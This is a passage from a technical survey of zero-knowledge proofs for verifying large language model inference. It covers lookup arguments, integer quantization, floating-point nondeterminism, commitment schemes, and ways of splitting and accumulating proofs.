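Lookup tables for neural networks are smaller than those for zkVMs, but their size still limits their use. A table for a function of one 32-bit number needs 4.3 billion rows. Benno and colleagues write that EZKL can't build tables for large ranges, so it can use them only for small values.

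The exponential in softmax is easy to split across small lookup tables because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). A prover can use three tables of ten rows, one for each digit, instead of one table of 1,000 rows. To find exp(−1.23), it looks up exp(−1), exp(−0.2) and exp(−0.03) and multiplies the results, which gives 0.292.

zkLLM's protocol for attention, zkAttn, uses this method. It avoids the division in softmax by first subtracting a number from each row of scores, chosen so that the exponentials already add up to 1. The shifted scores are all zero or negative. The prover splits each one into digits, looks up the exponential of each digit and multiplies the results. It then proves that each row adds up to approximately 1, which confirms that it subtracted the right number. Very large digits need almost no table, since any nonzero value there makes the exponential round to 0. The lookups themselves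 go through tlookup, a form of LogUp that Sun and colleagues arranged so that a GPU can process a whole block of numbers in parallel. zkLLM works modulo a prime of about 255 bits, and in a field that large LogUp's identity carries over from blockchains as it stands.

Sable doesn't split the exponential. A single table of 2^23 rows, about 8.4 million, serves every attention head in every layer. Solberg divides softmax into these steps:

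1. The prover names the largest score in the row and proves that it belongs to the row.
2. It subtracts each score from this maximum and looks up the exponential of minus the difference. The table has no rows for negative differences, so the same lookup also proves that no score is larger than the claimed maximum.
3. It adds up the exponentials, writes the total as a 16-bit number times a power of two, and looks up the reciprocal of the 16-bit number.
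4. It multiplies the attention-weighted sum of the values by this reciprocal and rounds the result.

Normalization similarly uses a table of reciprocal square roots. Sable keeps all of these functions in one table of 2^26 rows and tags each row with its function. About half the rows are needed for rounding instead, and list the numbers from 0 to 2^k − 1 for each k up to 24.

### Rounding after a matrix product

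Adding up thousands of products of 8-bit numbers gives results of up to about 29 bits. The network has to scale these down before the next layer, or the numbers would keep growing until they exceeded the field's prime. Scaling down means dividing by a power of two and rounding, but finite-field arithmetic has no rounding operation.

To prove that 1,003 divided by 16 rounds to 63, the prover adds 8 (half of 16) to 1,003 and subtracts 16 · 63, which leaves 3. A range lookup shows that this remainder is between 0 and 15. Answers of 62 and 64 would leave 19 and −13, so both would fail the lookup.

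The prover also needs a second lookup to show that the quotient is small. Division by 16 always has an answer modulo p, so without this check a dishonest prover could choose any remainder and solve for the quotient. With Sable's prime, a remainder of 2 gives a quotient of 1,997,537,344. The second lookup rules out such false quotients because they are always huge.

These range checks serve their original blockchain purpose, since zkVMs use them to show that numbers are valid machine words. Neural networks need many of them. Sable's pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 16,384 tokens uses roughly 700 billion lookups, of which about 346 billion are softmax exponentials, going by the dimensions that Solberg gives. Another 174 billion come from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which use six lookups for each of their 27,648 units on every token. One of the six applies the activation function, SiLU, and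 the other five are for rounding and range checks. SiLU therefore accounts for only about 4% of all the lookups.

### More lookups than the prime allows

LogUp detects a false pair that occurs k times unless k is a multiple of p. In arithmetic modulo 17, for example, a prover that repeats a false pair 17 times adds 17/(X − a) = 0 to the left-hand side, so the false pairs don't change the sum. Haböck therefore requires the number of lookups to be smaller than p.

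Blockchain provers could meet this condition easily. *LogUp*, from the documentation of the zkVM Miden, mentions it in passing. Miden's prime has 64 bits, so the limit is about 1.8 × 10^19 lookups. With Sable's 31-bit prime, the Qwen pass needs more than 300 times as many lookups as the limit allows. Drawing X from a larger extension field, as small-field provers do for other checks, doesn't help, because p copies of any number still add up to 0 in that field.

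A dishonest prover would have enough identical lookups to exploit this. For each token, softmax must assign every later token a proportion of 0. Sable skips most of these later tokens but processes some along with the valid scores, looking up the same input for each. The Qwen pass includes about 2.7 billion of these identical lookups. With plain LogUp, a prover could give exactly p of them the same nonzero result, and the proof would pass even though the outputs for some tokens depended on later tokens.

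The chunks that Solberg introduced hold at most 2^30 lookups each, about half of p, so no false value can occur p times within one. A single run of GKR over the table covers every chunk, because the prover combines all the columns of counts into one using random weights that the verifier picks.

The extra work is moderate. The Qwen pass needs at least about 650 chunks, each with a count for every one of the 2^26 rows. That makes about 44 billion counts, or about 7% of the 600 billion trace values the prover has to commit to anyway. The identity is unchanged, but LogUp and 31-bit primes, two blockchain techniques that each worked well, were unsafe together at this scale until Solberg adapted the protocol.

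### What could make lookups cheaper

Lookups dominate the overhead in zkGPT's proofs, but not in every proof. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the largest source of overhead varies with the proof system and the length of the input. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists non-linear functions and the conversion of real-valued arithmetic into field elements as two sources of overhead that often dominate.

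*A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) argues that choosing activation functions with a simpler form can't reduce the proving work per lookup in one important family of protocols. The result concerns Shout, a read-only memory protocol that Setty and Thaler describe in *Twist and Shout* and that Jolt Atlas uses. In Shout, the prover represents each lookup as a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking the table row it reads. For the five-row ReLU table, looking up −1 gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and looking up 2 gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Taking the dot product of each vector with the table's outputs, (0, 0, 0, 1, 2), gives the answers 0 and 2.

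Replacing ReLU with another function changes the outputs but not the rows of zeros and ones. The prover's work for each lookup depends only on those rows, so a function's symmetry or low degree doesn't affect it. Such structure can reduce only the work of handling the table itself, which the prover does once per proof. Jo found one remaining way to reduce the work per lookup, using fewer bits for the row number, and used it to build a faster prover with exactly the same outputs.

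*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) also proves a lower bound on this overhead. It measures an overhead of 110 to 190 times per non-linear activation, which matches the bound up to a constant factor.

Neither result prevents developers from using fewer lookups. Sable saves a lookup in its feed-forward layers because its SiLU table has rows only for inputs between −2^14 and 2^14. Looking up SiLU therefore also proves that the rounded input is in that range, which makes the second rounding check unnecessary. In contrast, splitting a table into digits, as zkAttn does, makes the tables smaller but requires several lookups for each exponential.

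Compilers that assemble circuits from standard parts tend to miss such savings. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes removing 788 lookups from a circuit for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one recurring pattern, the ReLU table already guaranteed an output between 0 and 128, but the next part of the circuit added 128 to that output and used another lookup to check that the result was between 0 and 256.

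## Floating-point arithmetic and integer models

The examples so far used whole numbers, which fit directly into a finite field. Language models use floating-point numbers, which a chip rounds after almost every operation. Blockchain developers never had to prove this kind of arithmetic, because every computer on a blockchain has to reach exactly the same result. Ethereum therefore counts balances in whole units of 10^-18 of a coin, and its virtual machine has no floating-point instructions. With no blockchain tool to start from, developers of neural-network provers borrowed methods from engineers who compress models so that they take less computing power to run.

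### BF16 and FP8

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, like scientific notation with powers of two. BF16, a common format for language models, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The 7 fraction bits and an unstored leading 1 give 8 significant binary digits. BF16 numbers between 128 and 256 are therefore 1 apart, and those between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. The usual FP8 format for weights and activations has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. Its numbers are 2 apart between 16 and 32, so it cannot represent 17.

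When a result falls between two representable numbers, the standard rule picks the nearer one. If the result is exactly halfway, the rule picks the number whose last fraction bit is 0. In BF16, 257 is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256. This makes the result of an addition depend on the order:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

FP8 has the same problem with 16, 1 and 1, which add up to 16 or 18 depending on the order. With four numbers, there can be three different results. In BF16, adding 256, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 256, adding them in two pairs gives 258, and adding the three small numbers first gives 260. The exact answer is 259. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

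### Why one prompt can have several outputs

Hardware and software both affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers. On Nvidia's A100, the circuits for matrix products add eight products to a running total at a time, and software cannot change how they do this. Software determines the rest, such as how to cut a large matrix into tiles and whether to split a long sum into parts. It selects a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) based on the shapes of the matrices. Those shapes depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, so a customer's result can depend on how many other people are using the service.

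In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) measured these effects in vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the batch size, GPU model and software were fixed, even on different physical cards. Adding requests to the batch generally changed the numbers for the first request, though the text of the added requests made no difference. The batch-size effect disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the software then chose the same kernel for every batch size, but it remained when the model was generating text. Major updates to the kernel libraries changed internal values by 1% to 5%.

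Cankaya found real randomness only in some kernels for integer-compressed weights, where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Small differences matter because the model picks one token at a time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and every later token may then change. Solberg concludes that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs. Cankaya's results suggest a narrower claim, that it usually is a function, but one whose inputs include the batch size, the GPU model and the software versions, which customers don't know.

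Fixing the order of additions would make the function well defined, but proving it would still take a lot of computation. Thaler's matrix protocol avoids the individual multiplications only because each entry of the product is an exact sum. If the hardware cuts off digits after every eight products, a sum of 4,096 products involves 512 roundings. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices then takes about 8.6 billion roundings, and the prover would have to account for each one. With exact sums, the prover would only have to account for rounding the 17 million finished entries.

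### Building an integer model

The usual solution is to convert the model to integer arithmetic. Solberg describes this process in detail for Sable, whose integer model of Qwen2.5-32B starts from the published BF16 weights.

The conversion begins by quantizing, which means replacing each number with a small integer times a shared scale. Suppose a column of weights is (0.74, −0.31, 0.05) and a row of activations is (2.6, −1.1, 0.4). With a scale of 1/128, the weights become (95, −40, 6). With a scale of 1/32, the activations become (83, −35, 13). The dot product is

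95·83 + (−40)·(−35) + 6·13 = 9,363,

and dividing by 128 · 32 = 4,096 gives 2.286. The original numbers give 2.285.

Sable uses integers from −127 to 127 for the inputs to most matrix products, with one scale for each row of activations and typically one for each column of weights. All the products within a sum then share a scale, so the prover can add them exactly and rescale once at the end. Every scale is a power of two, so rescaling is a division that range lookups can prove.

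A few activations in a language model are much larger than the rest, and a single one makes the scale coarse for its whole row. To prevent this, the conversion program multiplies the activations by a random rotation matrix, which spreads the large values across the row. It builds the reverse rotation into the weights, so in exact arithmetic the output stays the same. The idea comes from QuaRot, a compression method unrelated to proofs.

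The next step is to fix every rounding rule, because a prover that can choose between two valid results can influence the output. In Sable, halves round up when the prover rescales a sum. If two tokens tie for the highest score, Sable picks the one with the lower index. When the model samples tokens at random, the random numbers come from a seed that depends on a number the customer chooses. The prover also has to show that each row of activations uses the finest scale that fits, since a dishonest prover could otherwise pick a coarser one and change the result.

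The lookup tables for non-linear functions also have to be the same on every machine, but mathematical libraries and chips give different last digits for functions such as the exponential. Solberg computes the tables for the exponential and SiLU in double precision, then recomputes to 60 digits any entry very close to a rounding boundary. A published hash commits to the finished tables.

### Staying below the prime

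Finally, every value must stay small enough not to wrap around the field's prime. Sable's prime is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or 2,130,706,433. Its longest dot products have at most 2^15 terms, each no larger than 127² = 16,129, so their sums stay below 2^29, which is just over a quarter of the prime.

In attention, the softmax exponentials are integers of up to 2^10, so their sum over 2^20 tokens can reach 2^30, which is still below the prime. If each exponential is multiplied by an 8-bit value before adding, the sum would exceed the prime on long inputs. Sable therefore splits this second sum into blocks of 4,096 tokens, whose totals stay below 2^29, and rounds each total before adding it to the others.

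As with rounding, a missing bound can let a false result pass. For normalization, Sable has to scale a sum of squares into the range from 2^14 to 2^16, and it multiplies small sums by a power of two to get them there. A sum of 130,050 is too large and needs to be divided. But a dishonest prover could multiply it by 2^14 instead:

130,050 · 16,384 = 2,130,739,200 = p + 32,767.

The result modulo p is 32,767, which is in the required range, so the model would continue with the wrong scale. Sable blocks this with a lookup that allows multiplication only for sums below 2^16. When Solberg tested a forgery of this kind, the verifier rejected it, but it accepted the same proof after Solberg removed the lookup from both programs.

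zkLLM and zkGPT don't need such tight bounds, because any intermediate value fits in their much larger fields, at the price of slower arithmetic. The small primes from blockchain provers do carry over to neural networks, but only with a proven limit on every value.

These limits leave small gaps in the integer model. If an input to SiLU falls outside its table, for example, the model has no defined output and an honest prover has to stop. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of benchmark text and in 160 stress-test sequences of 4,096 tokens each, and found none. Someone who knows the weights could still search for a prompt that triggers one.

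### What exactness costs in accuracy

Solberg compared three integer models with their BF16 originals and with ordinary FP8 versions. Perplexity and token agreement come from the WikiText-2 test set of Wikipedia articles. Token agreement is the share of positions where a version's highest-scoring ("greedy") next token matches the BF16 model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

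| Model | Version | Perplexity above BF16 | Agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Integer | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Integer | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
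| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Integer | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer models produce a different token at 11% to 18% of positions, yet they lose at most 1.7 points on either benchmark. One likely reason is that many positions in ordinary text have several reasonable next words, and swapping one for another rarely changes an answer. FP8 is a fairer baseline than perfect agreement because companies already serve models in that format. It changes 4% to 5% of tokens, noticeably fewer than the integer models do.

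Benchmark scores can also miss changes in behaviour. On GSM8K, the provable integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the BF16 model. An ordinary 8-bit integer version did so 324 times, so the change isn't limited to provable models.

Solberg traced the losses by making one step at a time more precise. For Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the softmax tables with double-precision arithmetic didn't help. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the attention queries and keys removed 37% of the perplexity gap. For Qwen3-32B, the largest improvement came from not rounding the input to the last matrix product in each layer. The main known losses therefore come from rounding numbers to 8 bits before a matrix product, not from the lookup tables.

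More bits would conflict with the small prime. Scores computed from 12-bit queries and keys would reach 2^30, far beyond the range of Sable's exponential table, so the prover would have to round every score first. Solberg estimates that this would raise the proving time for Qwen2.5-32B by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. Better calibration adds no work to the proof. For the two Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision more evenly between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the perplexity gap.

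FlashProve, a prover from Anthropic, also replaces the model with an integer function and uses tables for the non-linear steps, but it works modulo a 64-bit prime. According to Solberg, the integer model's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of WikiText-2 text. Both rates are lower than the 13.7% for Sable's Qwen2.5-32B, but they don't show which conversion method is more accurate, because FlashProve's figures are for a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and come without benchmark scores.

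DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs, uses 12-bit quantization. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports no "significant loss in accuracy" for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. A sum of 2^15 products of 12-bit numbers can reach 2^37, so this precision wouldn't fit a 31-bit prime without splitting the numbers into parts.

### Proving floating-point operations

A prover can also follow the floating-point rules themselves. To prove that 256 + 1 = 256 in BF16, it has to:

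1. supply the sign, exponent and digits of both numbers;
2. prove which exponent is larger;
3. shift the digits of the smaller number to line them up;
4. add the digits and adjust the exponent if the result has become too long or too short;
5. round the result, including the rule for halfway cases.

Most of these steps need range checks or lookups, while adding two field elements needs neither. Mystique, a prover from 2021, reduced the overhead by converting values back and forth between field elements and bits, so it could compute matrix products with field arithmetic and use logic circuits for functions that depend on individual bits. Cryptographers have since proved inference even in double precision, but matrix products remain the obstacle because they contain so many additions.

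Non-linear functions are much better suited to floating-point proofs than addition is. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a table of that size can hold any function of one BF16 number exactly. A table for adding two BF16 numbers would need 4.3 billion rows.

*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 analysis by noze, quotes a technical post in which the start-up Attestable says it proves all non-linear operations in floating point but converts matrix products to integers. The company specifies 8-bit integers in another passage, and in a third says only that "almost all" operations use floating point. noze points out that these statements aren't identical. Attestable had also not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, so outsiders couldn't check what its proofs cover. Even on the most favourable reading, the proofs concern a model with 8-bit matrix products,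 not the original BF16 model.

Research on reproducible inference addresses the other half of the problem, pinning down what the floating-point model computes. One approach is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. Another approach is to keep the kernels unchanged and record the batch size, which adds one number per pass through the model.

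To show that this is enough, Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It predicted every bit of a full pass through Qwen3 4B. The program has to imitate many details of the hardware, and uses a table of the GPU's exponential for every possible 32-bit input. Auditors who have the weights can use it to check a computation exactly, but they have to rerun the model, so it doesn't provide a short proof or keep the weights secret. In principle, a prover could prove the same emulation, but the proof would have to cover all the roundings inside each matrix product.

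### Accepting a range of results

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to integer models because "the surrogate is not what runs". If a company serves a BF16 model and tries to prove an integer version of it, the two will sometimes give different results, and even an honest company then can't produce a proof. That failure also leaks information, because whether the results match depends on activations that are supposed to stay secret.

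Song's alternative leaves the BF16 or FP8 model unchanged. The server records the inputs and outputs of the model's operations as it runs. Afterwards, the prover commits to these records and randomly samples blocks of work to prove. For each block, it recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and proves that the recorded output lies within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, this method didn't wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix products.

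It proves something weaker than exact correctness. By default, the prover draws 105 samples from each of three pools of work. If half the work in a pool is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is 2^-105. But a company can skip just under half the work without violating the guarantee. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving.

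The allowed error also lets a dishonest company skip some of the work. Attention gives many tokens so little weight that leaving them out changes the result by no more than rounding does. In Song's measurements on Qwen3-4B, a company that knew exactly which tokens to skip could avoid 34% to 55% of the computation at lengths of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and stay within the error limits. Recording one more value from each attention step reduced this to 19% to 37%. An exact integer model prevents such skipping because the proof covers every token's contribution.

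### Which model the proof covers

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the goal as letting a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced each response. With an integer prover, the committed model is the integer version, so the proof shows that this version gives the answer the customer received. It shows that the customer was using the model they know by name only if the company serves the integer version and customers know it as the product.

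Generating replies with the BF16 model and proving them with the integer model would rarely work. At 86.3% agreement per token, a 20-token reply would match in full about 5% of the time if the disagreements were independent. Real replies would probably match more often, since a model usually assigns higher probability to text it generated than to Wikipedia text, but long replies would still often fail to match.

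Serving the integer version is practical. Solberg's software generates text with it about as fast as an FP8 model when handling one request, and at 79% of the FP8 speed when handling 32. A company that serves the integer version has to publish its accuracy, because the BF16 original's scores no longer apply to the model customers use.

With open weights, customers can also check that the integer model came from the published checkpoint by running Solberg's conversion program on that checkpoint and comparing the resulting commitment with the company's. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, so a few weights may round differently on different hardware, in which case the commitments won't match. Customers can't run this check with closed weights, so a company could convert a cheaper model, publish its commitment under the better model's name, and produce valid proofs for every answer.

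## Memory, commitments and fixed weights

A company can commit to its weights once, but the prover must commit to the intermediate results for every request, and these take up far more space. For a 16,384-token pass through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's prover commits to 600 billion values. At four bytes each, they fill 2.4 terabytes, about 75 times the space of the model's 8-bit weights.

A program that only runs the model needs less memory because it can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. A prover has to commit to all its lookups before it receives the random challenges that test them, and it needs the same values again to answer those challenges. Attention accounts for most of the total because Sable commits to every softmax exponential. It doesn't commit to the scores used to compute them, because sumcheck can reduce a claim about the scores to claims about the much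 smaller query and key matrices.

Fine-tuning has the same problem. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover, now called VeriLoRA, for steps of LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. To prove one step on a single training example for a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated 2,933 GB of GPU memory in total, but never more than 80 GB at once, because it handles the layers in turn. The total is large partly because each field element takes 32 bytes, a size that follows from VeriLoRA's type of commitment.

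### Elliptic-curve commitments

Blockchain provers use two families of commitment, one based on elliptic curves and one on hash functions. KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, belongs to the elliptic-curve family. It treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial f and relies on a number τ that nobody may know. Participants in a ceremony jointly generate τ and publish the curve points G, τG, τ²G and so on. τ stays secret as long as at least one of them is honest. The prover multiplies each point by the matching coefficient and adds the results to get the commitment, f(τ)G.

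The weight and constant of the single neuron, (3, 2), give the polynomial f(X) = 3 + 2X, which equals 13 at X = 5. To prove this value, the prover subtracts 13 and divides by X − 5:

(3 + 2X − 13) / (X − 5) = (2X − 10) / (X − 5) = 2.

The prover sends a commitment to the quotient, which here is the number 2. The verifier then confirms that 2 · (τ − 5) = f(τ) − 13 using a pairing, which can check one multiplication between numbers hidden in curve points. If the prover claims a false value such as 14, the division leaves a remainder and no polynomial passes the check.

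The commitment and the opening proof are each a single curve point, however long the data is. This small size suited blockchains. Neural-network provers can reuse the published ceremony points unchanged.

Hyrax, another elliptic-curve scheme, needs no secret number. It arranges N values in a square and commits to each row separately, so the commitment consists of about √N points. VeriLoRA uses Hyrax, but it has so many intermediate values that its commitments still total 136 to 233 MB for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Computing them took 156 to 554 seconds, and the rest of the proof took 122 to 249 seconds.

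### Hash-based commitments

Hash-based schemes first encode the data so that changing any value changes much of the encoding. A Reed–Solomon code treats n values as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at, for example, 2n points to produce a codeword. Two different polynomials with n coefficients agree on fewer than n of these points, so changing a single value changes more than half of the codeword. The prover then builds a Merkle tree over the codeword and publishes the root.

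To open the commitment, the prover repeatedly folds the data in half. Given a random number r, it replaces each pair of neighbours (a, b) with (1 − r)a + rb. The matrix A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] from the example of Thaler's protocol becomes the list (1, 2, 3, 4). Folding it with r = 4 gives (5, 7), and folding again with r = 2 gives 9. This is A(2, 4), the value the verifier needed at the end of that example.

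The prover also commits to a codeword for each folded list. The verifier picks random positions and checks that each new codeword follows from the previous one. This folding test comes from FRI, a protocol developed for STARKs. BaseFold combines it with a sumcheck, which suits provers that work with multilinear extensions. Solberg adapted BaseFold for Sable so that tensors of different sizes share one opening. The smaller tensors join once folding has reduced the larger ones to their length.

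Hash-based schemes work in small fields and would probably survive an attack by a quantum computer that would break elliptic-curve schemes. But hash-based proofs are large, because every sampled position comes with a path of hashes through the Merkle tree.

Xia and colleagues compared three commitment schemes by proving one transformer block with Expander, a GKR prover that supports all three. One of them, Orion, is hash-based and uses a code other than Reed–Solomon.

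| Scheme | Family | Field | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax | Elliptic curve | 254-bit | 13.5 s | 0.96 MB | 5.8 s |
| KZG | Elliptic curve | 254-bit | 14.2 s | 0.90 MB | 6.1 s |
| Orion | Hash | 31-bit | 9.3 s | 6.56 MB | 2.4 s |

Orion cut proving time by about a third and produced a proof about seven times as large. The fields also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the commitment scheme. Committing and opening took at most 5.5% of the proving time under any of the three schemes, so eliminating both steps would have saved less than a second. The smaller field probably explains most of the speedup, since the sumchecks took 80% to 85% of the time.

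Commitments take more time in other provers. Xia and colleagues found that committing took 18% to 25% of DeepProve's time on a GPU, not counting the openings.

### Smaller fields

Elliptic-curve commitments need fields of about 256 bits, because an attacker could work out the numbers hidden in the curve points if the fields were much smaller. Hash-based commitments have no such limit, so STARK developers could switch to small primes.

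Smaller elements save memory and arithmetic. The 2.4 terabytes of committed values in the Qwen pass would take up 19 terabytes with 32-byte elements. To multiply two 256-bit numbers, a 32-bit processor splits each into eight words, computes 64 small products, then reduces the result modulo the prime. A 31-bit multiplication needs only one product before the reduction.

Neural networks are well suited to small-field provers because most of their values are small. Sable uses 8-bit weights and passes 24-bit values between layers. By contrast, Ethereum's basic number format and signatures use 256-bit numbers, which a small-field prover has to split into many pieces.

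The saving is less than eightfold in practice, because the random challenges must come from a larger extension field. After the first round of a sumcheck, Sable's tables have half as many entries, but each takes four words instead of one.

Most provers for language models still use elliptic curves. zkLLM uses a Hyrax-style commitment, and DeepProve uses a variant of KZG. Xia and colleagues found no open-source hash-based prover that could handle a large language model end to end, although Sable, released the same month, does so.

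### Streaming and recomputing

Even with small fields, whether a prover can finish often depends on memory. Moving data took at most 8% of proving time where Xia and colleagues measured it. But one VeriLoRA step for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 GB, more than a 40 GB GPU can hold, and finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. The computer's main memory can also run out. DeepProve needed 60 GB of main memory to prove a 270-million-parameter model on 64 tokens, and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens.

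Sable avoids storing the full witness by making two passes over the model. The first pass runs forward. For each layer, it builds the witness, commits to it, counts the lookups, then deletes everything except the layer's input. After the last layer, Sable hashes the commitments to get the random numbers for the lookups. The second pass runs backward from the output, as GKR does, and recomputes each layer's witness from the stored input before proving that layer.

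The stored inputs consist of 64 tables with 16,384 × 5,120 numbers each. At four bytes per number, that is about 21 GB, less than 1% of the full witness. Storing only these inputs saves memory but requires the prover to compute the witness twice. Engineers who train large networks also recompute activations to save memory, so little of this technique comes from blockchain work.

### Splitting a proof into parts

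A single long proof is also hard to spread across many processors. Fiat–Shamir challenges depend on all earlier messages, so a GKR prover can't start proving a layer until it has finished the one after it. Memory access slows the work further. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkGPT hardly got faster beyond 16 threads.

zkComposer cuts the model into groups of layers and proves each group separately. The prover first runs the model and commits to the activations at each cut. The proofs on either side of a cut use the same commitment, one for its output and the other for its input, so a dishonest prover can't use different activations in the two. Once these commitments exist, the prover can work on all the groups at the same time.

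Existing general tools for linking proofs, such as LegoSNARK, require both proofs to commit to the same polynomial. Neural-network provers add different random masks in each proof, so the polynomials differ even when the activations match. Using the same masked commitment in both proofs removes this mismatch without an extra linking proof.

On a 192-core server, splitting GPT-2 into 12 parts reduced the proving time for 64 tokens from 147.7 seconds to 30.6. For 256 tokens, splitting the prompt as well as the model gave 48 parts and made the prover 6.84 times as fast as zkGPT. All the parts ran on one server, but in principle each could run on its own machine.

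However, the unsplit baseline was slow compared with the 21.8 seconds that Qu and colleagues had reported for zkGPT, though their figure was apparently for 32 tokens. Sanjaya and colleagues count the time spent committing to the weights in every proving time, which may explain part of the difference. A company that reuses that commitment might gain less from splitting.

Proving the parts in parallel saves little memory because they are all in memory at once. Proving them one after another reduced peak memory for 64 tokens from 240.5 GB to 31.9 GB but took 288.5 seconds, about twice as long as the unsplit proof. For prompts of 64 to 256 tokens, sequential proving cut memory by a factor of 5.1 to 8.1 and took 1.4 to 2.1 times as long.

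*NanoZK* applies a similar idea to Halo2 circuits, with separate proofs for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. A chain of SHA-256 hashes links the commitments at the boundaries. The prover computes these hashes outside the circuits because each one would otherwise add about 25,000 constraints. In principle, splitting the proof this way divides peak memory by the number of layers.

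The evidence is weaker than for zkComposer. The tests on complete layers stop at a width of 128, while GPT-2 has a width of 768, so the times given for GPT-2 are projections. At a width of 256, a single layer needed more than the test machine's 64 GB of memory, so splitting by layer can't help at that width.

### Accumulation and recursion

Splitting leaves the verifier with many proofs to check, and accumulation merges them before the check. Suppose a prover wants to merge the claims 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover adds 10 times each number in the second claim to the matching number in the first, which gives 42, 53 and 206.

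The new numbers don't satisfy the original equation, so the prover uses a relaxed version that multiplies the right-hand side by 1 + 10 and adds a correction:

42 · 53 = 11 · 206 + 10 · (−4) = 2,226.

The −4 comes from multiplying numbers in one claim by numbers in the other, and the prover has to send it before learning the random number. If either original claim were false, the relaxed equation could hold for at most two values of the random number.

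With KZG, the verifier can follow these steps without seeing the numbers, because adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. Merkle roots can't be added this way, so hash-based schemes need other methods.

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) adapts Mira, an accumulation scheme for KZG-based proofs, to neural networks. It compiles a model into basic operations, proves each one, and merges most of the proofs that have the same form. Mira adds proofs to a running total one at a time, but ZKTorch can merge any two partial totals, so many merges can run in parallel. This cut the proving time for Llama-2-7B from 5,976 seconds to 2,645.

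That proof was 22.85 MB and covered a single token, and the prover ran on a server with 4 terabytes of memory. zkLLM took less time to prove a larger model's computation on a whole prompt, although it used a GPU. ZKTorch's strength is that it supports 61 types of layer used in image, speech and language models. Accumulation makes its proofs smaller, but the prover still has to commit to every intermediate tensor. When Xia and colleagues tested ZKTorch on a small network, commitments took 56% of the proving time.

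Recursion wraps a large proof in a small one, which requires writing the verifier's checks as a circuit. STARK developers usually pair recursion with a hash function designed for finite-field arithmetic. Sable uses the ordinary hash function BLAKE3, which is harder to express in a circuit but doesn't require trusting a newer hash.

Solberg cut the number of times the verifier runs BLAKE3's core function for a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million. Proving the constraints for one run takes 2.8 microseconds, so all 4.2 million runs would add about 12 seconds, or 13%, to the proving time. The circuit that proves this hashing is the only part of the recursive proof that Solberg has built so far.

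### Committing to the weights once

Streaming, splitting and recursion all handle data that changes with every request. The prover can reuse its commitment to the fixed weights, an advantage blockchain provers mostly lack, but it still has to open that commitment in every proof.

Xia and colleagues measured how long these openings take in VeriLoRA. For a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, varying by less than 1%. Over the same range, the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. The time for the whole proof rose from 38 to 253 seconds, so the share spent opening the weights fell from 30% to less than 5%. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, taking about 12.4 seconds to open the weights at every length.

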